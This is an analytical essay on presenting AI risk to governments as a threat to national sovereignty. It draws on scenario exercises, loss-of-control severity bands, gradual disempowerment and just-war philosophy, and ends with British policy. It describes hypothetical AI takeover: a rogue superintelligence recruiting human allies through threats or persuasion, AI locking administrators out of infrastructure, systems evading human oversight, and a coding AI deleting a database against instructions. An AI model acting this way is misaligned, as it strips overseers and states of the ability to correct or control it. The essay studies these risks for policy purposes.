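# Presenting AI risk to governments as a loss of national sovereignty instead of mass death

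## The argument, its terms and its origins

AI safety policy is the set of rules, institutions and agreements governments use to try to prevent large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes safety tests before release, limits on what companies may build, emergency plans and treaties. The best-known case for it is the mass-death argument. Some researchers think AI could kill most or all people, and they want governments to act before it can. The sovereignty argument is that a state could lose its authority to an AI system, or to whoever directs one. Governments treat such a loss as a security threat regardless of how many people die.

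Written out as premises and a conclusion, the mass-death argument looks like this:

1. Developers may build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.
2. A superintelligence may be misaligned: it may pursue goals that its developers and users did not intend.
3. A misaligned superintelligence could kill most people, or all of them.
4. Governments ought to act against anything with a real chance of killing people on that scale.
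5. So governments ought to adopt AI safety policy.

And the sovereignty argument like this:

1. Developers may build AI so capable that whoever or whatever directs it could override a state's decisions.
2. The state's lawful authorities may not be the ones directing it.
3. A state whose decisions others can override has lost its sovereignty, in whole or in part.
4. Governments ought to act against anything with a real chance of taking away their state's sovereignty, however many people die.
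5. So governments ought to adopt AI safety policy.

Replacing mass death with loss of sovereignty changes nearly every premise of the argument. It no longer requires superintelligence, because a system might break a government's control of its territory without outperforming people at almost everything. It doesn't require misalignment either, because a perfectly obedient system used by a foreign army or an ambitious general would be enough. The mass-death argument also depends on officials accepting a duty towards humanity as a whole, while the sovereignty argument relies on a duty that every defence ministry already accepts.

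As it stands, the sovereignty argument is missing a step before its conclusion. The mass-death argument leads fairly directly to caution at home, because a misaligned superintelligence would be as deadly from a country's own laboratories as from anyone else's. But if the worry is that somebody else will direct the AI, a government could respond by making sure that it directs the AI first. This would mean racing, or speeding up AI development to stay ahead of a rival at the expense of safety.

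### Sovereignty, control and power

Sovereignty is a state's final authority over its territory (internal sovereignty) and its independence from outside powers (external sovereignty). A government lacks internal sovereignty if it cannot enforce its laws in its own capital, and external sovereignty if it takes orders from abroad. Ministers and chip makers also use "sovereign AI" to mean a country's control over the chips, data centres and models it relies on. AI ownership sovereignty is a clearer name for that, because a country could own every chip within its borders and still lose its authority to an AI system running on them.

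Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a consensus document by a large international group of experts, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that cheats on a test could already meet the European definition, read literally, but would fall far short of the report's.

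Both definitions are about control over the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from what people want to keep doing. It defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, disruption alone can cause people to lose that ability, without any AI gaining it. If the systems a government relies on fail and it can no longer pay pensions or direct its police, it has lost some of its authority, even if nobody else has gained it.

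An AI takeover, by contrast, has a winner, because AI systems gain lasting power over human institutions against human wishes. The usual expectation is disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide how their societies are run. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three things the word can mean. Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the direction of civilisation. The sovereignty argument relies on the possibility that a state could suffer something like disenfranchisement while its citizens still lived well.

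Bales distinguishes all three from extinction, though he sees links in both directions. Disenfranchisement would remove the safeguard of having decisions made by people who care whether humanity survives, and extinction would end human influence. The most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely great power, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative.

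### Degrees of lost control

A review by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, helps show how much of the discussion of loss of control is about extinction. They read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 described an outcome concretely enough for a cost estimate. They placed those 12 on a chart of severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), used economic damage as a proxy for both, and divided the chart into three bands.

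| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion in damage | 0 | A coding system wipes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, hard and costly to contain, but possible | 8 | An AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure; hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
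| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | 4 | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment, led by the US Department of Homeland Security, of which events count as national-level emergencies. The assessment set the threshold for a cyberattack on data at $1 billion in losses, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. Two thirds of the concrete scenarios therefore stop short of extinction but still reach a scale that security officials already treat as their responsibility.

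That helps the sovereignty argument, but less than the ratio suggests. The twelve scenarios are ones that writers have imagined in detail, and the chart contains no probabilities. The eight bounded scenarios include deadly events, among them two engineered pandemics and a large-scale war. The two axes, severity and persistence, are also less independent than they look, because the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both.

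A more serious problem is that money is a poor measure of authority. A bloodless coup might cost an economy very little, and a country that took instructions from a foreign superintelligence might grow faster than before. Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method. Their bands are useful for showing that many degrees of harm lie between a deleted database and human extinction, but they were not designed to identify when a state has stopped governing.

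### Four ways to lose authority

A state could lose its authority to an AI system, to a rival state with superior AI, to a company or faction that uses AI to seize power, or to nobody in particular, by gradually handing over decisions. Canadian officials worked through versions of all four in a one-day scenario exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, ran it with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. The participants, about thirty in all, included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The resulting report is *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), by Cass-Beggs and da Mota. They picked five scenarios out of thirty combinations, mainly because these were extreme and neglected, so the set doesn't indicate what is likely.

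In the Ottawa scenario of a "rogue" superintelligence, the AI at first needs people and gets their help through employment, threats or persuasion. It may give its human allies new medicines, or weapons to use against their enemies. Once it can act in the physical world on its own, it stops needing them. The AI ends up in charge, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota see a severe risk that it would disempower or destroy humanity. A state would lose its sovereignty just as completely without any killing, if the AI found it easier to govern people than to remove them.

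Bales sets out the usual reasoning for why an AI system would seek power: money, technology and influence help with almost any goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that this reasoning proves less than its defenders suppose, because AI models do not behave like single-minded pursuers of one narrow goal and they pick up a range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still considers misalignment a real risk, on the more modest ground that capable systems are unpredictable and hard to control.

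The policy that follows is prevention everywhere, by agreement, because no state gains anything from a rogue system of its own making. Stix and colleagues make the same point about the extreme end of their scale: events in one country could bring about a permanent loss of control that strikes all of them, which gives each government a selfish interest in what the others build. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add emergency plans, up to destroying the data centre where the system runs or shutting down large parts of the internet. They put the underlying thought bluntly: "In the case of rogue ASI, the AI is the enemy." (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

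If a rival state wins instead, the AI obeys that state, and the threat comes from the people in control of it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that anyone in control of a superintelligence would have "effective omnipotence" over anyone without one. The losing country might keep its flag and parliament and lose no citizens, yet do what the rival government wanted. If two states were nearly level, however, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect a much higher risk of catastrophic war, especially early on, when each side might misjudge the other.

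Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend arms-control agreements and limits on the use of AI in key military decisions. They also mention the threat of mutual sabotage, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). But a minister who accepted the same description of the danger could just as well conclude that the country needs its own crash AI programme.

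The winner could also come from inside the country. In one version of the Ottawa scenarios, five private companies (two American, two Chinese and one from elsewhere) each control a superintelligence and now in effect direct their governments and armed forces. A political or military leader could try something similar from within the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger at length in their 2025 study of AI-enabled takeovers by humans, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite.

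The discussion of security forces in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shows the mechanism most clearly. Even a totalitarian ruler has so far needed people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders, join a coup or stand aside while others carry one out. Automating enough of their work weakens this check. A seizure of power that used machines in place of soldiers might need few accomplices and perhaps no shooting.

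Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose checks and balances inside both companies and governments, so that no chief executive or president alone controls the most capable systems. They would also bring AI companies under democratic state control before they reach superintelligence. They recognise that this would only shift the danger to the state, since an executive that controlled both the army and the AI would be harder to resist than one that controlled only one of them. They tentatively suggest placing the most powerful systems under an international body whose members include rival military powers, each able to retaliate if another tried to seize control. This fits awkwardly with an argument about sovereignty, because a state would have to give up sole authority over its most powerful instrument to keep its authority over everything else.

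In the remaining case, states gradually become less accountable to their citizens without anyone seizing control. Kulveit and colleagues observe that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. This dependence has pushed governments towards public education and wider political rights. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI came to produce most of the taxable income, run the security services and draft and interpret the laws, the same might happen in every state.

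Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, that could look like success to the people living through it. Crime falls, services improve and elections continue, while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. People would hold sovereignty "nominally". In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, the state acts to preserve itself and treats its people as a nuisance to be managed. Deaths are not part of the mechanism, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in extinction, because AI systems might outbid people for the land, energy and other resources that people need.

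It is much less clear what a government should do about this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy, and strengthening human influence where it is weakening. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Making each AI system obey its developer would not be enough, since every system could do as asked while people still lost influence over society. Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose limits on automation in key domains such as nuclear missile launch, and expect these limits to need international coordination.

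The reason is that states compete, and those that keep people involved in decisions may fall behind those that do not. A government that adopts AI at full speed to protect its external sovereignty may therefore be giving away its internal sovereignty. However, I would not rely too heavily on this forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

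"The state" can mean the machinery of government or the people and constitution that the machinery is supposed to serve. After a successful coup the machinery may be stronger than ever, and in the gradual case it may gain power over citizens as they lose power over it. Neither is a loss of sovereignty if sovereignty belongs to whoever controls the ministries. The sovereignty argument covers all four cases only if sovereignty belongs to the lawful authorities and, ultimately, the public. Officials in a democracy should find that easy to accept, but an autocrat may not, since he may see an automated police force as strengthening his own sovereignty.

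The other complication is whether anyone could control a superintelligence at all. The scenarios in which a rival state or a company wins with one assume that somebody can. Cass-Beggs and da Mota find this highly unrealistic on short timelines, but they include such scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a government that builds one before its rival loses its own authority to the system instead of gaining authority over the rival. People may well keep control of weaker systems, though, and use them against each other.

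### Where the argument came from

By 2021, people worried about AI were asking why governments discussed existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent ruin) in the language of national security. One answer was that national security has enormous budgets, and anyone who wants part of them for existential risk has to show that it threatens national security. The objection was that the safety of one country is too narrow a frame for a danger to everyone on Earth.

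For a time the mass-death argument prevailed. On 30 May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading AI scientists and company heads signed a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to place that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. The sentence is the mass-death argument in its shortest form, and it doesn't mention states or who holds power. The press release listed disempowerment with misinformation among the immediate risks, separate from the threat to human existence.

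Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) clearly shows the change of emphasis. He complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. He then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and they think ten times as fast as we do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed the passage under the heading "AI with nation-state power".

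Amodei coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in an earlier essay on the benefits of AI, and in the later one he used it to describe the dangers. The adviser's worries closely follow the sovereignty argument. The adviser asks whether the new country is hostile and could dominate the world militarily, whether terrorists could hire its inhabitants, and what would happen if a dictator or a rogue company built and controlled it. The adviser also asks whether it could wreck the world economy merely by trading peacefully, and what such rapid change might destabilise. Amodei writes that a competent official's report would probably call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". News reports that quote those words as his own assessment slightly misrepresent him, because he attributes them to an imaginary official.

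Comparing AI to a foreign country turns an unfamiliar danger into one that governments have whole departments to handle. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a foreign country has its own territory, and its neighbours can reach it only by diplomacy or force. At least for now, the data centres that house frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, are on the territory of existing states, which can send inspectors or cut the power. Amodei puts the question of authority first, but he hasn't dropped the older fear of mass death, and the same essay discusses ways in which an AI might come to exterminate humanity.

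The sovereignty argument raises two questions. The first is whether its premises hold up without a high death toll and convince officials, legislators and voters. The second is whether the argument leads governments to race.

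## Why the argument does not depend on a high death toll

US government agencies often have to decide whether a safety rule is worth what it costs. They put a money value on the deaths the rule would prevent, and anyone can apply the same method to AI safety policy. In its simplest form:

benefit = reduction in the probability of a takeover × population × share of the population killed × value of a statistical life

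The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay, on average, to reduce small risks of death, not on what a person would pay to escape certain death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. Economists find out what people would pay by asking them, or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

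Suppose a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, adopts a policy that lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.9%.

| Share killed in a takeover | Deaths prevented, on average | Benefit at $13 million a life | Benefit at $14.2 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 340,000 | $4.4 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| 10% | 34,000 | $442 billion | $483 billion |
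| 1% | 3,400 | $44 billion | $48 billion |

The last column uses $14.2 million, the current official value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with 2025 as their base year, so $13 million is slightly low. The other inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how far any policy would lower the probability of a takeover or what share of people would die in one.

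A policy costing $100 billion would pass this test if a takeover killed 10% of the population and fail it if a takeover killed 1%. But the formula counts only the dead. On this reckoning, a takeover that killed nobody and left an AI system in charge for ever would cost nothing at all. Correcting this takes one more term, for what the survivors lose:

benefit = reduction in probability × (population × share killed × value of a statistical life + value of lost self-government)

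If 1% die, the deaths account for $44 billion of the $100 billion, and the value of self-government must account for the other $56 billion. Since the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting the loss, losing self-government must be valued at about $56 trillion, or $164,000 per resident. If nobody died, it would have to be valued at $294,000 per resident.

The same calculation is easier to judge as a cost per resident. The policy costs each resident $294, of which $130 pays for protection against death. It is worth the full cost if the average resident would pay the other $164 to lower the chance of permanently losing self-government by 1 in 1,000. Someone who would pay that treats the loss as about as bad as a 1-in-80 risk of dying. Plenty of people have run greater risks for their country's independence, though many of them were conscripts who had little choice.

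In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They want to show that the case for such measures doesn't depend on longtermism, and in particular on the claim that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

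With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley then use inputs unfavorable to their case, valuing each life at $7 million and discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive. With the inputs they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

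This shows that the mass-death argument doesn't need to appeal to future generations. The result still depends on mass death, though, because it uses the five-in-nine figure. An AI takeover that spared most people would fall outside the paper's definition of a global catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley take their figure for AI risk from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. Existential risk covers permanent ruin as well as extinction, so a lasting takeover with billions of survivors could qualify. But Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10% as the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Some of the harm in that 10% may be lost self-government, which their method doesn't price.

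Cheap policies can pass a cost-benefit test even if a takeover would kill few people. Shulman and Thornley set aside at most about $10 billion of their package for AI safety and governance. If takeovers killed only 1% of people, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in takeover risk would still be worth nearly $12 billion on their most cautious inputs. If the AI work achieved that reduction by itself, it would just about pay for itself, even with no value placed on self-government. Adding that value matters for expensive policies, such as a long halt to frontier development, which could also delay cures and consumer goods.

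### Defending independence without pricing it

Governments seldom weigh the value of independence against the cost of protecting it. A defence ministry assumes that the country must remain independent and asks what that requires, whereas a transport ministry asks how much a life is worth before it pays for a crash barrier. If officials think of AI takeover as a threat to independence, they need neither the $164,000 figure nor a death toll to justify guarding against it.

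International law takes a similar approach. The UN Charter recognises an inherent right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, reads this as permitting war in response to any armed attack, however minor. David Rodin, in *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, points out that a state using this permission may kill enemy soldiers, kill bystanders as a foreseen side effect, and fight on even if more of its own citizens will die than if it had given in.

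Rodin argues that, in practice, lawyers, strategists and philosophers give a state's survival "virtually infinite value" when they weigh it against lives. During the Cold War, both superpowers said they were prepared to fight a nuclear war that would have destroyed them both rather than lose their sovereignty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its "very survival" was at stake. Michael Walzer, the most influential modern writer on just war, thinks that a state facing a danger like Nazi conquest may deliberately kill innocent civilians.

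All this helps anyone making the sovereignty argument, but it would also justify too much. If independence had infinite value, even a one-in-a-billion chance of takeover would justify any expense, and perhaps a war. Shulman and Thornley object to longtermism for the same reason. It would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and no democracy could sustain such a policy. Defence ministries avoid this conclusion because they have to rank threats within a budget, so in effect they put a price on independence, though they don't publish it.

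The legal comparison also has a narrower weakness. The Charter refers to an armed attack, and an AI system that gained power through contracts, persuasion and the gradual transfer of decisions might never carry one out.

### The bloodless invasion

Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem for more than twenty years. If a foreign army intends to annex part of a country and will hurt only those who resist, what would justify killing its soldiers? *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* recounts that Rodin raised this problem in a 2002 book. He held that people may kill only to protect their most important rights, such as the right not to be killed, maimed or enslaved. He didn't count political independence among these rights, so he concluded that a state has no right to fight a bloodless invasion.

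Rodin returned to the subject in *The Morality of Defensive War* (2014), a collection edited by Cécile Fabre and Seth Lazar. He began with the American food company Kraft, which took over the British firm Cadbury in 2010 against fierce opposition. Cadbury, founded by Quakers in 1824, had its own values, a model village and a very loyal workforce. Walzer says a state may fight because it protects a community with a shared way of life. Cadbury was also such a community, but nobody thought its staff would be justified in defending it with guns.

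Rodin considers several differences between a country and a company and finds that none explains why only a country may kill to resist a takeover. The legality of Kraft's takeover of Cadbury doesn't explain it, because nobody may kill to stop a fraudulent takeover either. Democracy doesn't explain it, because Kuwait had a right to defend itself when Iraq invaded, though it was not a democracy. The British retailer John Lewis, which its employees own and govern, has no more right to an army than Cadbury had.

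Invaders, unlike Kraft, threaten to kill, but Rodin argues that this is a reason against resisting, because the threat is conditional, like a highwayman's demand for your money or your life. He imagines an armed man who moves into your house, eats your food and makes your family work for him. You could defeat him, but one of your children would probably die. Rodin suspects most people would think it wrong to fight unless the man was likely to kill someone anyway. A government that resists a bloodless invasion similarly puts its own citizens' lives at risk.

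Seth Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, accepts much of this reasoning and draws the opposite conclusion. His target is reductionism, the view that the ordinary rules about killing in self-defence also govern killing in war. He sets out the argument in numbered premises, which come down to the following:

1. Ordinary morality allows people to kill someone who is not to blame for a threat only if the threat is to a vital interest, such as life or freedom from torture.
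2. Some invaders threaten only political interests, which are not vital.
3. Defenders can't repel an invasion without killing many people who are not to blame for it.
4. So reductionism can't justify defence against a purely political invasion.
5. Any acceptable theory of war must be able to justify it.
6. So reductionism is false.

Rodin accepts the fourth step but rejects the fifth. Rodin and a defender of the fifth step cannot refute each other with an example, because they disagree about what the example shows.

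Fabre, the book's other editor, tries to reconcile reductionism with national defence. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* describes her two-stage proposal. The defenders may first use non-lethal force to protect their political rights. If the invaders respond with lethal force, the defenders may kill to save themselves. But the defenders could still prevent any deaths by giving in at the second stage. If they fight, they are by then defending their own lives, and any protection for their country's independence is a side effect.

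McMahan takes a position between Rodin's and the traditional one. In the Falklands War of 1982, about 650 Argentine servicemen died over the sovereignty of islands with 1,800 inhabitants. McMahan thinks those deaths may have been proportionate, but that killing 100,000 would not have been. The difference is hard to explain, because if each invader deserves the same treatment, the total shouldn't matter. He answers that the invasion does a fixed amount of harm, so each invader's share shrinks as the number of invaders grows. Helen Frowe, another reductionist, would instead judge each attacker by the whole threat to which he contributes. Her approach keeps the share from shrinking, but it doesn't settle whether a political loss is serious enough to justify killing.

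McMahan also shows how a war can be justified when no single invader has done enough to lose his right to life. Let *d* be the harm of being killed and *x* the most harm that an invader has made himself liable to suffer. Killing him inflicts an extra harm, *y* = *d* − *x*, which the defenders must justify as a lesser evil. If they have to kill *n* invaders, they must justify *n* × *y*. They can reasonably do so when there are millions of victims and *n* is small. He adds that an invader's threat to kill makes him liable to more harm, that a mild occupation may turn brutal, and that such invasions would become more common if nobody ever resisted.

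*Toward a Collectivist National Defense* instead argues that some goods belong to a people as a whole and can't be divided into benefits for individuals. It adds that a people is allowed to prefer its own way of doing things, because otherwise it would have to surrender to any aggressor who left it no worse off. This reply matters most for AI because it is the only one that would still apply to a ruler who treated everybody well.

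### From invading armies to AI takeover

All these philosophers are asking when a state may kill for its independence, but most AI safety policy doesn't kill anyone. A government that requires safety tests or limits the size of a training run has to justify the expense and the loss of commercial freedom, which is much easier than justifying killing. Rodin uses the example of Cadbury's sale. British ministers had the legal power to stop it and chose not to, partly because they valued an open economy. If they had stopped it, critics would have objected on economic grounds.

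Rodin does not recommend surrender either. He calls political aggression a great evil and wants new institutions to prevent it, instead of a right for each state to go to war. An agreement that kept anyone from building an AI system capable of takeover would be a good example of such an institution. So even if Rodin is right about war, a peaceful version of the sovereignty argument still holds.

His objection does apply once a government considers force, such as sabotage or an air strike on a data centre. But if AI systems carry out most of a takeover, there may be few human attackers. In McMahan's calculation, *n* would then be close to zero, and so would *n* × *y* (assuming that destroying an AI system harms nobody). Force could still harm bystanders, because engineers work in data centres and hospitals depend on the networks that a government might shut down. A strike on another country's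 data centre could also start a war between people.

The conditional threat becomes more troubling if an AI system has already taken over and hurts only those who resist. The whole population would then be in the position of the family with the armed man in the house, and on Rodin's reasoning they should probably submit. This dilemma does not arise before a takeover, because nobody has to die to put a safety rule in place. A government that accepts the case against resisting after a takeover therefore has even more reason to prevent one.

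The philosophers' examples also assume that conquest need not be permanent, which might not be true of conquest by an AI system. McMahan doesn't count an indefinite occupation with martial law, curfews and tight limits on emigration as mild, even if few people die in it. He thinks it resembles captivity, which people may kill to prevent. A permanent AI takeover could fall into the same category, but only if the AI restricted people's lives in similar ways rather than leaving them free to travel, work and complain.

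Permanence also weakens one of Rodin's arguments for giving in. He says that a state gains little by fighting today to deter later attacks, partly because it may find a way to protect itself with smaller losses in the meantime. That is sensible if the state will have another chance to protect itself, but it would not have one after a permanent takeover.

McMahan points out that Poland survived partition by Germany and the Soviet Union, the murder of much of its educated class and decades of rule by proxy from Moscow. A people can keep its identity without its independence. But Poland also regained its independence, after the power that dominated it had weakened. An AI system wouldn't grow old or leave a disputed succession, and if it controlled every country, no foreign army could liberate them. It could still break down or split into competing systems, so it is reasonable to fear that the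 loss of independence would be permanent, but this isn't established.

The last assumption is that the conqueror is human. McMahan discusses John Steinbeck's novel *The Moon Is Down*, in which an occupying colonel needs a town's miners to dig its coal, and one of his soldiers is so lonely that he goes to a widow for sympathy. McMahan also thinks that Argentina's generals would have treated the Falkland Islanders decently, because abusing them would have turned world opinion against the junta. An AI system might not need human workers, feel lonely or care about world opinion.

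John Locke argued in 1689 that a robber who has someone in his power can take everything else from them, whatever he says he wants. McMahan accepts a limited version of this argument, in which victims may treat a mild aggressor as murderous from the start if there is a serious risk that he will become so. This helps the sovereignty argument without requiring its supporters to predict that an AI takeover would kill many people. But they still rely on the fact that the survivors would have no protection if the AI later decided to kill them.

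If everybody knew that an AI ruler would always be kind, people would be safe and prosperous under it but would decide nothing important. The case against such a ruler rests entirely on the value of governing oneself, which *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* defends. Rodin thinks this value is too slight to kill for, but it may still be worth $164.

### Whose authority is at stake

One objection is that a state's interest is not the same as its people's. Officials may call something a threat to the nation when it threatens only their own positions. Rodin argues that states have moral standing only because of what they do for individual rights and welfare, and he thinks states have often sacrificed huge numbers of people for their own status. A policy to protect sovereignty from AI could also put the state's interest above its people's, for example if a government used it to justify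 surveillance of its critics.

The reply is to count only what the people lose. The formula values lost self-government at what residents would pay to keep it, and gives no weight to the government's attachment to its own power. This also answers Rodin's objection to appeals to popular feeling, that believing something is worth dying for doesn't make it so. The objection is fair about killing, but cost-benefit analysis takes people's preferences much as they are. An agency that prices road deaths, for example, doesn't ask whether drivers are right to value their lives.

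This reply makes the argument weaker for people who have little say in their government. If sovereignty matters only because people govern themselves through it, they have less to lose. Rodin observes that even in a democracy most citizens vote once every few years and rarely deal with officials. Someone who already feels ignored by the government may not care much who or what is in charge. Advocates can answer that a vote is valuable mainly as insurance against a government that starts to treat its citizens badly, though this answer is weaker where elections change little.

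The sovereignty argument is weakest in authoritarian states. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* says that a state below a certain threshold of value has a correspondingly weaker claim to favour itself. A dictator who lost power to an AI system would lose something that was never rightfully his, and his subjects might be better off.

International law protects the sovereignty of authoritarian states as well as democracies, and most people think Poland was entitled to resist Germany in 1939, although it was not a democracy. A better reason to care about an authoritarian state's sovereignty is that dictators die and regimes fall, so a people that doesn't govern itself today may do so in thirty years, and a permanent takeover would end that possibility.

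Advocates can persuade an autocrat to accept limits on AI by appealing to his wish to keep his authority, whether or not he deserves that authority. But in doing so they help protect his rule as well as his country. Advocates who use a moral version of the sovereignty argument in democracies and appeal to rulers' self-interest elsewhere should admit that these are different arguments.

### What the argument still has to prove

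Dropping the high death toll removes one disputed premise. Several others remain:

- **Survival.** A takeover must be able to leave many people alive. If nearly every takeover led to extinction, the sovereignty argument would still be sound, but it would add little to the mass-death argument.
- **Duration.** The loss must be lasting, or at least very hard to reverse. A week in which ministers could not control their own systems would be an emergency, but hardly worth $56 trillion.
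- **Effect of the policy.** The policy must make a loss of authority less likely. One that sped up development or put too much power in a few hands could do the opposite.
- **Cost in authority.** Inspections and treaties limit what a state may do. They must cost less self-government than they protect.

Above all, advocates have to show that a takeover is probable enough to act on. Shulman and Thornley cite three estimates. Ord's is 10% over a century. Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from advanced AI at more than 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment.

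None of these estimates separates death from lost authority. That suits the sovereignty argument in one respect, because any event that kills everyone also ends every state. The probability of losing sovereignty is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction, and it is higher if takeovers sometimes leave survivors. People who doubt that an AI would kill everyone may still think it could end up in charge.

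But the numbers are weak evidence. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates more speculative than those for the other two risks they study, and they mention an earlier survey in which small changes of wording shifted researchers' answers implausibly far. All three estimates also date from 2020 to 2022. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes it more plausible that somebody will soon build a system capable of taking over, but doesn't show whether such a system would try.

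In the worked example, where a takeover would kill 1% of the population, the case for the $100 billion policy depends heavily on how much it lowers the probability of takeover. If it lowers the probability by a full percentage point, the deaths prevented are worth $442 billion, which justifies the policy without counting the value of self-government. If it lowers the probability by only 0.01 points, each resident would have to value self-government at about $2.8 million to justify the cost, which is more than most people will ever own. Nobody can yet say which reduction is closer to the truth. A government that treats takeover as a security threat can avoid this calculation by refusing to price its independence, but it must still decide how likely a threat has to be before it acts.

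## Sovereignty and security in official strategies and bills

Governments have been writing about losing control of AI since at least 2021, usually without mentioning deaths. Their strategies, warnings and bills can be compared by the harm they name, who or what causes it, whether they mention deaths, and what remedy they propose. The meaning of "sovereign" varies. British ministers tend to use it about owning technology, while the MP behind a British bill to ban superintelligence uses it about a state staying in authority.

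### British strategies and warnings

The British government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 has one sentence on the subject, in which the government promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) and "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". "Non-aligned" means misaligned, so the source of the risk is the AI itself. The sentence doesn't specify the changes, and it mentions neither deaths nor the state's authority. The government said it would work with defence and security bodies and with researchers to prevent catastrophic risks.

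In November 2023 the UK government set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. All the examples in the government's announcement involved people misusing AI, for instance to make chemical weapons, hack computers or commit fraud. Ministers added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

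The government redescribed loss of control as a security problem without dropping it, although the institute's new name suggests a turn away from misaligned AI and towards criminals and hostile states. One of the institute's teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on aligning them with human intentions.

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, director general of the UK's domestic security service, MI5, included AI in his annual account of threats to the country. He spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and that AI might never "mean" any harm but could still cause it. He thought MI5 and other agencies should already be considering "what defending the realm might need to look like in the years ahead".

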